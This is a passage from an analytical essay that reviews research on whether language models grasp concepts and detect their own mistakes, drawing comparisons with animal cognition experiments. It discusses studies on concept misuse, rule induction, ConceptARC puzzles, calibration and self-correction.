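Researchers still need behavior to interpret what they find inside a system. A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues had to check whether changing the activations changed the moves. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that even if a brain scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that they understood it if they kept misapplying it. If a concept is an ability, internal evidence could not replace evidence of what a system can do. Internal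 evidence is more direct if a concept is a representation, but the system must still be able to use that representation. An experimenter who found a state that correlated with trees in a model or a pigeon would have to change it and see whether the answers about shade, planks and firewood changed too.

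## How language models classify and generalize

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often language models misuse concepts that they can define. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice), and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2 percent of them. They then tested how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

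In the classification task, a model had to say whether something was an instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. In the generation task, the model had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

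| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers overall | Wrong answers, best to worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5 percent | 23.5 to 33 percent |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40 percent | 23 to 62 percent |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40 percent | 29 to 52 percent |

The reported rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figure to make guessing score 1. They didn't double the other two rates, because guessing wouldn't produce a correct haiku half the time.

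*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. But the post halves all three failure rates, including those for generation and editing, which had not been doubled. The game theory results show this. Each model wrote one example for each of nine concepts, and GPT-4o's failure rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. Seven is odd, so the rate can't be the result of doubling a whole number of ninths.

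### Why the models failed

Some of the generation tasks were hard for reasons that have little to do with having the concept. In a mixed strategy equilibrium, players choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, and neither could do better by changing. One task asked for a game in which a given player takes the first action with a given probability, say 30 percent. This probability has to leave the *other* player indifferent between their two actions, so it depends on the other player's payoffs. Someone could define the equilibrium perfectly and still get this backwards. If the other player's first action yields 7 more than their second when the given player takes the first action, it must yield 3 less when the given player takes the second (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3).

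Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. When the task was to write a story showing two psychological biases but not a third, no model failed more than 27 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 never failed.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme. A model that receives text in chunks has no direct access to how words sound, so it may have trouble with rhymes and syllables for the same reason that it has trouble with long numbers. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o could recognize the bad rhyme afterwards.

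The classification errors are harder to excuse, since the models only had to answer yes or no, but some of the questions were matters of judgment. For the biases, models read Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, such as a man worried that his girlfriend was secretive about her phone. They then had to say whether the writer showed a particular bias, such as naive cynicism. An answer counted as correct if it matched that of at least two of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got 41 percent of these questions wrong, but only 9 percent of those on game theory, where the answers are much clearer. The other six models got 18 to 27 percent of the game theory questions wrong, which is still a lot for models that had just defined the concepts.

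This task resembles the transfer tests given to pigeons because at least some of the poems were new to the models, though nobody knows how many similar poems were in their training data.

The experiment's biggest weakness is still that it has no results for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but these don't show how unusual the models' failure rates are. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would do better than the models, which is probably right for haikus but less obvious for a game with a specified equilibrium.

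Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which a model passed only if it both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether models that passed could answer ten further questions. The extra requirement helped only modestly, but answering ten questions in a row correctly is a demanding standard. A model that gets each question right 72.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 4 percent of the time. With 95 percent accuracy on each question, it will still get all ten right only 60 percent of the time.

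### Models judging their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like a person who thinks haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern, or it might apply the concept differently on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in a separate conversation and asked whether each one was an instance.

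They doubled these scores as well, so 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than guessing. They report scores from 0.02 to 0.64, though the lowest in their table is 0.03.

| Model | Score | Judgments that conflicted with the model's own example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32 percent |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 30.5 percent |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5 percent |
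| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 4.5 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2 percent |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5 percent |

Three of these, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Two of them had the lowest scores. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0, which didn't use it, did better than o1-mini.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who always wrote and accepted haikus with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, instead of 5-7-5, would score 0, which means perfect consistency. DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent with each other, but it got 23.5 percent of the classification questions and 52 percent of the edits wrong. Its low score suggests that its mistakes came from something more stable than random variation in its answers.

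In a further test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded their own answers. They were also told to put a subtle error into their answers, and they graded those versions too. Judged by whether an error had been requested, 31 percent of the grades were wrong. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

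Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because it misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. The reasoning models no longer had an advantage here. o3-mini's grades were wrong 33 percent of the time, compared with only 18 percent for Claude 3.5. The LessWrong post calls this puzzling. One possible reason is that subtle errors are much harder to spot than a plain non-instance. The instructions also told models to reject an answer if anything in its reasoning was wrong, so an overly strict grader would score badly even if it understood the concept.

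### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for the three tasks on models from 2026. There is some evidence that related problems persist. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still varied a lot in how consistently they applied concepts to their own work.

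*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to accept correct definitions for at least a quarter of the terms tested. Models were generally better at rejecting wrong definitions. GPT-5.2 sometimes reasoned correctly about a definition and then gave the wrong verdict, so at least some of the errors arose between the reasoning and the answer.

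The gap between knowing something and using it also depends heavily on the test. A model might recognize that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that she will put it back. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what people in a story know or believe with how well they apply this. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognized the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but answered only 27.5 percent of the applied questions correctly. On another set, the gaps ranged from almost nothing to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at one of the harder kinds of question. The failure rates for haikus and equilibria are therefore not a general measure of how well models use what they know.

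### From a description to a concept

Other researchers have found that models are good at identifying the concept a description fits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a reverse dictionary task. They gave the model Llama 3 70B one or more descriptions paired with the right words, then asked it for the word that fit a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The model produced exactly the right word 79.5 percent of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5 percent of the time with 24.

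The researchers then tried to mislead the model by putting the description they were about to ask about into the prompt, paired with a meaningless label such as a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. So the model wasn't just copying whatever had followed the description earlier in the prompt.

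Xu and colleagues conclude that the model infers concepts from how they relate to one another. A simpler explanation is that the other examples showed that the task was to name things, and the model then recalled the usual name. Its training text presumably included many dictionary entries that paired words with descriptions. The model did worse when the words in a description were scrambled, so it wasn't relying only on keywords, but it may still have memorized whole definitions. For this reason, the task only loosely resembles a transfer test. Describing newly invented objects and asking what one could do with them would better test whether the model had formed a concept from the description.

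Xu and colleagues measured how similar the model's activations were for different concepts. These similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. An older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers reached 0.46. The researchers also used the activations to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the older method and 33 percent for guessing.

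These results resemble the finding that rhesus monkeys confuse two fruits more often than a fruit and a tree. In both cases, members of a category are close together, although neither experiment rewarded the subject for grouping them. The monkeys presumably grouped fruits by how they look, whereas the model learned from how people write about them, so the similar patterns may have different causes.

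### Learning what "wudsy" means

An experiment by Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, is closer to the way experimenters train pigeons. The models had to learn an invented word, "wudsy", from examples, so its definition couldn't have been in their training data. They were given sets of one to five objects, described in phrases such as "medium blue rectangle", and had to label each object as wudsy or not. Before each new set, they received the correct answers for all the earlier sets. People had already done the same task with pictures.

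Under 34 of the 112 rules, whether an object was wudsy depended only on its own features, such as being blue or small. Under the other 78, it could also depend on the rest of the set, for example on whether the object was the only blue one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the last quarter of each list.

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Rules that can involve other objects |
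| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |

GPT-4 and Gemma, a much smaller model, seem to do as well as people or better on the rules about single objects. But a learner could score nearly this high by memory alone. With three sizes, three colors and three shapes, there are only 27 kinds of object, and each list contained about 75 objects. If every kind was equally likely to appear, about 90 percent of the objects in the last quarter of the list would be of a kind the learner had already seen. Remembering the answers for those and guessing the rest would give a score of about 95 percent. GPT-4 did a little better than that, so it probably generalized to some extent. Still, a pigeon that can memorize hundreds of slides could do well on this task without finding the rule.

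Memory helps much less with rules under which the same object can be wudsy in one set and not in another. On those rules, people did slightly better than Gemma and clearly better than GPT-4. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 70.9 percent after only 14 of the 25 sets.

#### What rule had the model learned?

GPT-4, unlike a pigeon, can be asked what rule it is using. Loo and colleagues had it state its rule before classifying each set, and its classifications followed the stated rule about 96 percent of the time, so it probably wasn't inventing rules unrelated to its answers. But by the end of each list, the rule it stated was equivalent to the true one for only 44 percent of the rules about single objects and for none of the other kind.

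GPT-4 often combined the features of objects that had been wudsy so far. For example, when the true rule was "the only blue circle in the set", it gave "small blue circle", which fitted 98 percent of the answers it had seen. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it gave a long list of shapes and sizes that fitted only 35 percent.

Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, might sometimes add one exception after another instead of finding a short rule. If so, the messy rules wouldn't distinguish GPT-4 from a person. In the original experiment, people's descriptions of their own rules were usually too vague to compare with GPT-4's.

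To compare models with people more closely, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma further on people's answers, including their mistakes. It then accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers on lists it hadn't trained on. Training it on the *correct* answers instead made it more accurate, but it then accounted for only 57.6 percent, so learning the rules well doesn't fully explain the fit to people. The model trained on people's answers fit them about as well on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of its training, although these shared parts with the other rules.

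Transfer was much weaker when the new rule used an unfamiliar idea. Training on a rule about having the minority color barely helped the model match people on a rule about the majority color. The trained model also never learned "same color as another object", which people learned easily. Among the rules Loo and colleagues discuss, this is one of the closest to the same-different tasks given to animals. The failure may come from the small model they used, but it shows that a model can score well on average without learning a particular relation.

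### The intended rule or a shortcut

Researchers have tested relations such as sameness more directly with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups its puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different.

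In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 of these puzzles. They presented each puzzle either as text, with a number for each color, or as an image. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Solver | Text | Image | Image, with the ability to run Python programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
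| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

Judged by these scores alone, o3 has the concepts when given text but not when given images. Beger and colleagues therefore also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether that rule used the intended concept. In more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, the answer followed the stated rule.

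In one puzzle, where numbers stood for colors, the solver had to output the middle color in a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but for the row 5, 2, 8, the middle number is 2 and the second smallest is still 5. An experimenter can tell which rule a solver is using by changing the order.

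With text, the models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did, so their scores overstated how well they had grasped it. With images, their scores understated it. A substantial share of their rules were right even though the models couldn't produce the correct grid, sometimes because they got its size wrong. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) similarly reports that on ARC puzzles, models found slightly better rules from images than from text, but their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on average when they had to apply a rule using images.

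Using a shortcut doesn't show that a model lacks the intended concept. Claude might well be able to find the middle of a row but have used another rule that also fitted the examples. People were less likely to take this shortcut because they saw colors, not numbers. A fair comparison could give people the numbers too, or renumber the colors at random in each example so that sorting by number wouldn't work.

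#### More puzzles and newer models

Asking for more answers per puzzle also helps catch shortcuts. A shortcut that gives the right answer for half of all new grids will pass one test half the time, but ten tests only once in 1,024 attempts. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. Because the puzzles are new, models can't have memorized the answers. The benchmark is therefore a good match for an animal transfer test, though the models may have been trained on many similar puzzles.

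The researchers tested only models whose weights are public, so the strongest commercial models may do much better. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the test grids right on average. Qwen3-32B, from the previous year, got 10.5 percent, so results can go out of date quickly.

Even the best model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues take this to show that models struggle to be consistent. But if a model had a 63.5 percent chance of solving each grid regardless of the puzzle, it would solve all ten only about 1 percent of the time. A rate near 24 percent means the best model's successes were concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if it had found the right rule for some and not others.

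Puzzles about same and different were among the hardest for the models. The best score was 44.1 percent, from Gemma 4. Qwen3.5-27B scored 36.3 percent, compared with 83.3 percent on puzzles about the center of something. Counting and ordering were also hard. These results are hard to compare with the difficulty that pigeons have with sameness, because the puzzles also require a model to find the objects and change the right ones, while a pigeon only has to peck.

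Inside the models, puzzles grouped together mainly by the action they required, such as recoloring or moving an object, and less by concepts like inside and outside. This suggests that the models used a general representation of moving things across very different puzzles. They could still have had a representation of insideness, since it could be present without determining how the puzzles group.

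*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues against drawing large conclusions from any of these puzzles because they mostly test a kind of perceptual abstraction, closer to seeing that two shapes are both triangles than to the abstraction used in science and mathematics. It adds that a five-year-old benefits from 500 million years of evolution in visual processing. These are good reasons not to infer from failures on grid puzzles that models can't reason abstractly. They matter less for comparisons with animals, since nearly all the animal experiments on sameness also use visual displays.

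### Matching a pattern or an object

Models that read images have also taken relational matching tests much like those given to crows and apes. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), the sample images share a pattern of sizes, such as small-large-small, and the model chooses between two other images. One has the same pattern but new objects. The other breaks the pattern but reuses objects from the samples, such as a blue circle and a red triangle.

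Young children and apes tend to choose the familiar objects at first, and people shift toward the pattern as they grow up. A similar shift happens within a model as it processes the images through a series of layers. Its activations fit the choice of the same objects in the early layers and the choice of the same pattern in the late layers. The shift comes earlier and more sharply in larger models.

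This test measures which match a subject prefers, so a subject that chooses the familiar objects may still see the pattern. Chimpanzees have passed relational matching when neither choice contained an object from the sample. A model could also choose the familiar objects because it sees the pattern badly. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) describes tests that check for such problems, for instance by asking whether lines in two images have the same length. A model that fails these tests may have trouble with sameness only because it can't see the lines well enough.

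Choosing the pattern is better evidence of a relational concept. But small-large-small is symmetrical, like ABA, so a model could succeed by picking the symmetrical image. A pattern such as small-small-medium-large would prevent this, and researchers could also use the same images to test crows.

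## How language models detect their own errors

Allen's second condition for having a concept is that an animal detects some of its own sorting mistakes, and his third is that it then sorts better because it detected them. Researchers have given language models many tests that seem relevant to these conditions, but the tests measure four different abilities: stating how likely an answer is to be right, declining questions the model would probably get wrong, noticing without outside feedback a mistake it has already made, and doing better on later cases because it noticed. Allen's conditions concern only the last two. The first two still matter because people can easily mistake success on those tests for proof that a model notices its mistakes.

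### Stating confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't help a model find its mistakes, because a model that gets 75 percent of its answers right would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 75 percent confidence.

A model's confidence helps find mistakes only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, which they calculate like ρ in the pigeon experiments. They pair each right answer with each wrong one and take the fraction of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, so confidence assigned at random scores about 0.5.

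Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four small models without reasoning training solve math problems and state their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95.3 and 99.9 percent. When Theron compared right and wrong steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished them with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, which is close to chance.

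Theron also changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 10 percent and let the model continue from there. This raised the share of correct solutions by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with inserting 95 percent. The models could therefore fix some mistakes that they hadn't noticed. But inserting doubt after a correct step lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 22.8 points. The models were reconsidering whichever step was marked as doubtful, and they relied on the experimenter to mark the wrong one.

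Confidence can be more informative when a model rates a finished answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.74 when Google's Gemma 3 27B rated its answers to trivia questions. But the model might have been rating the question rather than its answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge by giving lower confidence to questions that seem difficult, much as a monkey could learn to decline pictures of medium density.

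### Declining to answer

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, based a test on experiments in which animals can decline a trial. The model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it can and pass the rest to its teammate.

Ackerman corrected for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, and then checked whether models tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. Many did to some extent, and newer models generally did better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any of four sets of questions. The corrections may have missed some signs of difficulty, but the result is modest evidence that the models were using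 something other than how hard a question looked.

Researchers can also test whether confidence causes a model to decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that altering a model's activations changed how often it declined, and that about 67 percent of this effect came through changes in the model's confidence. The four models in the study declined between 27 and 82 percent of questions. This range may partly reflect how readily each model answers when it might be wrong, and not just how many questions it can answer correctly.

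*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining questions they shouldn't answer, such as those with too little information. This is probably because training sometimes rewards a guess but may not reward declining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect that a question has no answer and answer it anyway, so a model that fails to decline may still have detected the problem.

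### Agreeing with oneself

One obvious way to test whether a model notices its own mistakes is to ask it to judge its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a version of this test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took questions from five collections and had each model name the concept, such as Bayes' rule, that a question depended on. This gave 491 concepts in all. The model then had to produce something with a specified property and, in a separate prompt, judge whether its output had that property.

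The researchers collected 3,951 such instances using 12 tests. In two of the tests, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make a different option correct and then had to choose that option. In the other ten, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict. The table shows the average agreement on these ten, rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means the models always agreed with themselves, so a score of 0.60 means 80 percent agreement.

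| What the model had to write | Agreement with itself |
| --- | --- |
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| An example with attributes that all apply to it | 0.78 |
| An example with at least one attribute that doesn't apply | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 0.77 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | 0.66 |
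| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

The models differed a lot. When the task was to write a correct answer with incorrect reasoning, GPT-4o always agreed with itself, while the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05.

High scores are hard to interpret because "yes" counted as the consistent answer in all ten tests, so a model that always said yes would score a perfect 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need a better way to separate this tendency from real consistency. Several tests also asked models to write deliberate errors, and a model that recognizes those may still miss errors it makes by accident.

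Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether more consistent models are safer to use. They took 215 doctor-confirmed mistakes that models had made in medical conversations, such as not asking enough about a patient's fainting. For each model and medical concept, they compared the model's consistency with the share of related mistakes it repeated. More consistent models repeated more mistakes, even after they controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a consistency score 0.2 higher goes with about 25 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^(1.116 × 0.2) ≈ 1.25).

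This isn't good evidence that consistency causes mistakes. The relationship held between models, but an individual model was not noticeably more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it applied most consistently. With at most ten models to compare, some other difference between them could explain the result. The relationship also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test on incomplete reasoning.

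A model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. If a model wrongly treats fainting as needing no follow-up, it will leave follow-up out of its advice and then mark that advice as correct for the same reason. To detect its mistakes, a model has to reject its earlier answers more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

### Noticing a mistake

Kumaran and colleagues measured this directly. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again and judged whether it was right, and finally gave a second answer. It got 75.5 percent right the first time. It approved 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

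| First answer | Gemma approves it | Gemma rejects it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |

Gemma accepted its own answer about 907 times out of 1,000, which would be 0.81 on Mancoridis and Hitzig's scale, but it missed more than two thirds of its mistakes. When it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong 84 percent of the time (78 out of 93). Gemma received the same request to check after right and wrong answers, so the request did not indicate which answers were wrong. Allen requires only that an animal detect some of its mistakes, which Gemma did. It was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own, which makes sense because it had already favored its own wrong answers over the correct ones.

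Kumaran and colleagues found similar results when models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer than recalling trivia to what Allen had in mind, which was sorting things into kinds.

Gemma's accuracy rose to 79.2 percent with its second answers. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had approved, and about a third of the changes in each group were successful. Roughly a third of the successful corrections replaced an answer that Gemma had just called right, so a model can correct a mistake without having reported it. Gemma also failed to correct most of the mistakes it did report.

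For this reason, neither a rise in accuracy nor a tendency to change wrong answers more often than right ones is a good measure of error detection. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five models answer the same questions twice. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, people's average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent, while no model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points. Yet the models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the models could detect errors on this task.

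A model could produce this pattern without using its first answers. Suppose it gets the same half of the questions right every time and picks at random among four options on the rest. If it answers everything again from scratch, it will change 75 percent of its wrong answers but only 15 percent of its right ones, because most of its right answers come from the half it always gets right. Its accuracy will stay at 62.5 percent. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for an explicit verdict and by having the model always choose the most probable next piece of text, so that its answers didn't vary at random.

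Tao and colleagues also told the models which of their answers were wrong. The models then corrected between 17 and 41 percent of them, whereas choosing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33 percent. Some models did worse than chance even though they had been told about the errors, so a model's failure to correct an answer doesn't show that it failed to detect the error.

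### Signals inside the model

A model can reject an answer it has just treated as the most probable. If its confidence came only from the signal that selected the answer, the model would always rate that answer highest. Kumaran and colleagues therefore looked for a second, partly independent evaluation, and found evidence of one in Gemma's activations at the line break right after the answer. The model computes these activations before it reaches the request to check its work.

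A probe that read these activations predicted which of Gemma's wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from Gemma's outputs, including its stated confidence, reached only 0.715. The researchers then scrambled the information about the answer, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74 percent of this ability. So Gemma itself can use the signal that the probe reads.

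This is close to the "internal standard of comparison" that Allen thought error detection requires. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to recognition, as when someone can't recall a name but knows that the one they just said is wrong. But the experiment doesn't show what the standard represents. The model might be using knowledge of the thing in question, or only detecting that the question and answer don't usually go together in text.

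Several other probes predict errors without showing that a model detects them. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe applied before the model had written any code predicted whether the program would pass its tests. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. The model had not yet made a mistake to detect, so the probe may mostly have been measuring the task's difficulty.

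Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem because the difficulty stays the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once each question's difficulty was known, but still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that activations improved error detection by only 0.002 to 0.06 AUROC over what researchers could tell from the output. As with the recordings from monkeys' neurons, researchers would still need to show that the model uses this information.

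### What reasoning training changed

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning when asked to check it without feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that the results depend heavily on the task. The table shows what happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers, as percentages of the questions in each set.

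| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Right after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical formulas | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

On the expert exam, Claude abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers (8.5 out of 11). Many of those were probably lucky guesses, but the result is little evidence that Claude could tell which answers to keep.

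In the task with logical formulas, the model had to assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula was true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The model can therefore test its answer without relying on how it found it, which is the kind of independent check Allen's argument requires.

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) studied why other models don't. He placed the same mistake, such as a wrong sum, either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the success rate is lower when the mistake is in the model's own text. It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training. A model would have a blind spot of that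 size if, for example, it recovered from 80 percent of the user's mistakes but only 28.4 percent of its own (1 − 28.4/80).

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. For the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words like "wait" and "however" are rare in the examples used to train ordinary chatbots, but a typical example of text written by a reasoning model contains between 30 and 170 of them.

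Tsui's results suggest that reasoning training gets models to use an ability they already had. They are weaker evidence that this training teaches models to detect mistakes, because every test item contained one, so a model that wrote "Wait" after everything would do just as well. The experimenters had also planted these mistakes. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

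Reasoning models often check an answer after reaching it, but these checks rarely correct a mistake. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a math problem. More than 90 percent of the checks confirmed the answer the model already had, and generally fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The checks raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The study didn't count mistakes that a model fixed before its first answer, so models may notice more mistakes than these figures include. Still, a model's statement that it is checking its work is poor evidence that it would have caught a mistake.

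### Doing better afterwards

Almost all of these experiments test whether a model can fix the answer it has just given. An animal that takes back one wrong choice hasn't become any better at sorting. To meet Allen's third condition, a model must do better on *new* cases because it noticed an earlier mistake, which none of these experiments tested.

Training can make lasting improvements to a model's ability to correct itself because it changes the weights. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check their own solutions made them much better at finding and correcting errors as they reasoned.

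Neither result clearly meets the third condition. Tsui's examples came from other models, so the Llama model didn't improve by noticing its own mistakes. If training rewards a model for right answers, the reward already marks which attempts were wrong, much as food does for a pigeon. And the models got better at checking in general, rather than at telling one particular kind of thing from another.

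A model could also improve within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. This should count under Allen's condition, which doesn't specify how long an improvement must last or where the animal must store what it has learned. A birdwatcher who mistakes a falcon for a hawk, writes "check the wings" in a notebook and reads the note next time has learned from the mistake, even if they would have forgotten it without the notebook. An effect on the next case in the conversation is also enough to distinguish noticing a mistake from classifying the same thing twice.

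It is harder to establish whether noticing the mistake *caused* the improvement. In the proposed experiment with snakes and ropes, each monkey needed a partner to control for this. The control is easier with a model, because experimenters can copy a conversation, edit the copy and run the same model on both versions.

For example, experimenters could invent a kind of animal and explain what makes something a member, then describe individual creatures by appearance alone. After the model classified each one, they would describe how the creature behaves, without saying whether the model had been right. They would then make two versions of the conversation, one with the model's original answers and any corrections, and one with those deleted but all the descriptions kept. Both versions would continue with the same new creatures, again described only by appearance.

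If the model did equally well in both versions, it would have learned from the descriptions alone. If it did better with its own answers and corrections included, and mainly on creatures that looked like those it had first got wrong, the best explanation would be that it had noticed its mistakes. The corrections might help only because they are in the text, in which case another model reading them would improve just as much. That would show that the model had stored what it learned in the text, but it would still have had to notice its mistakes to write the corrections.

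## How language models recombine concepts

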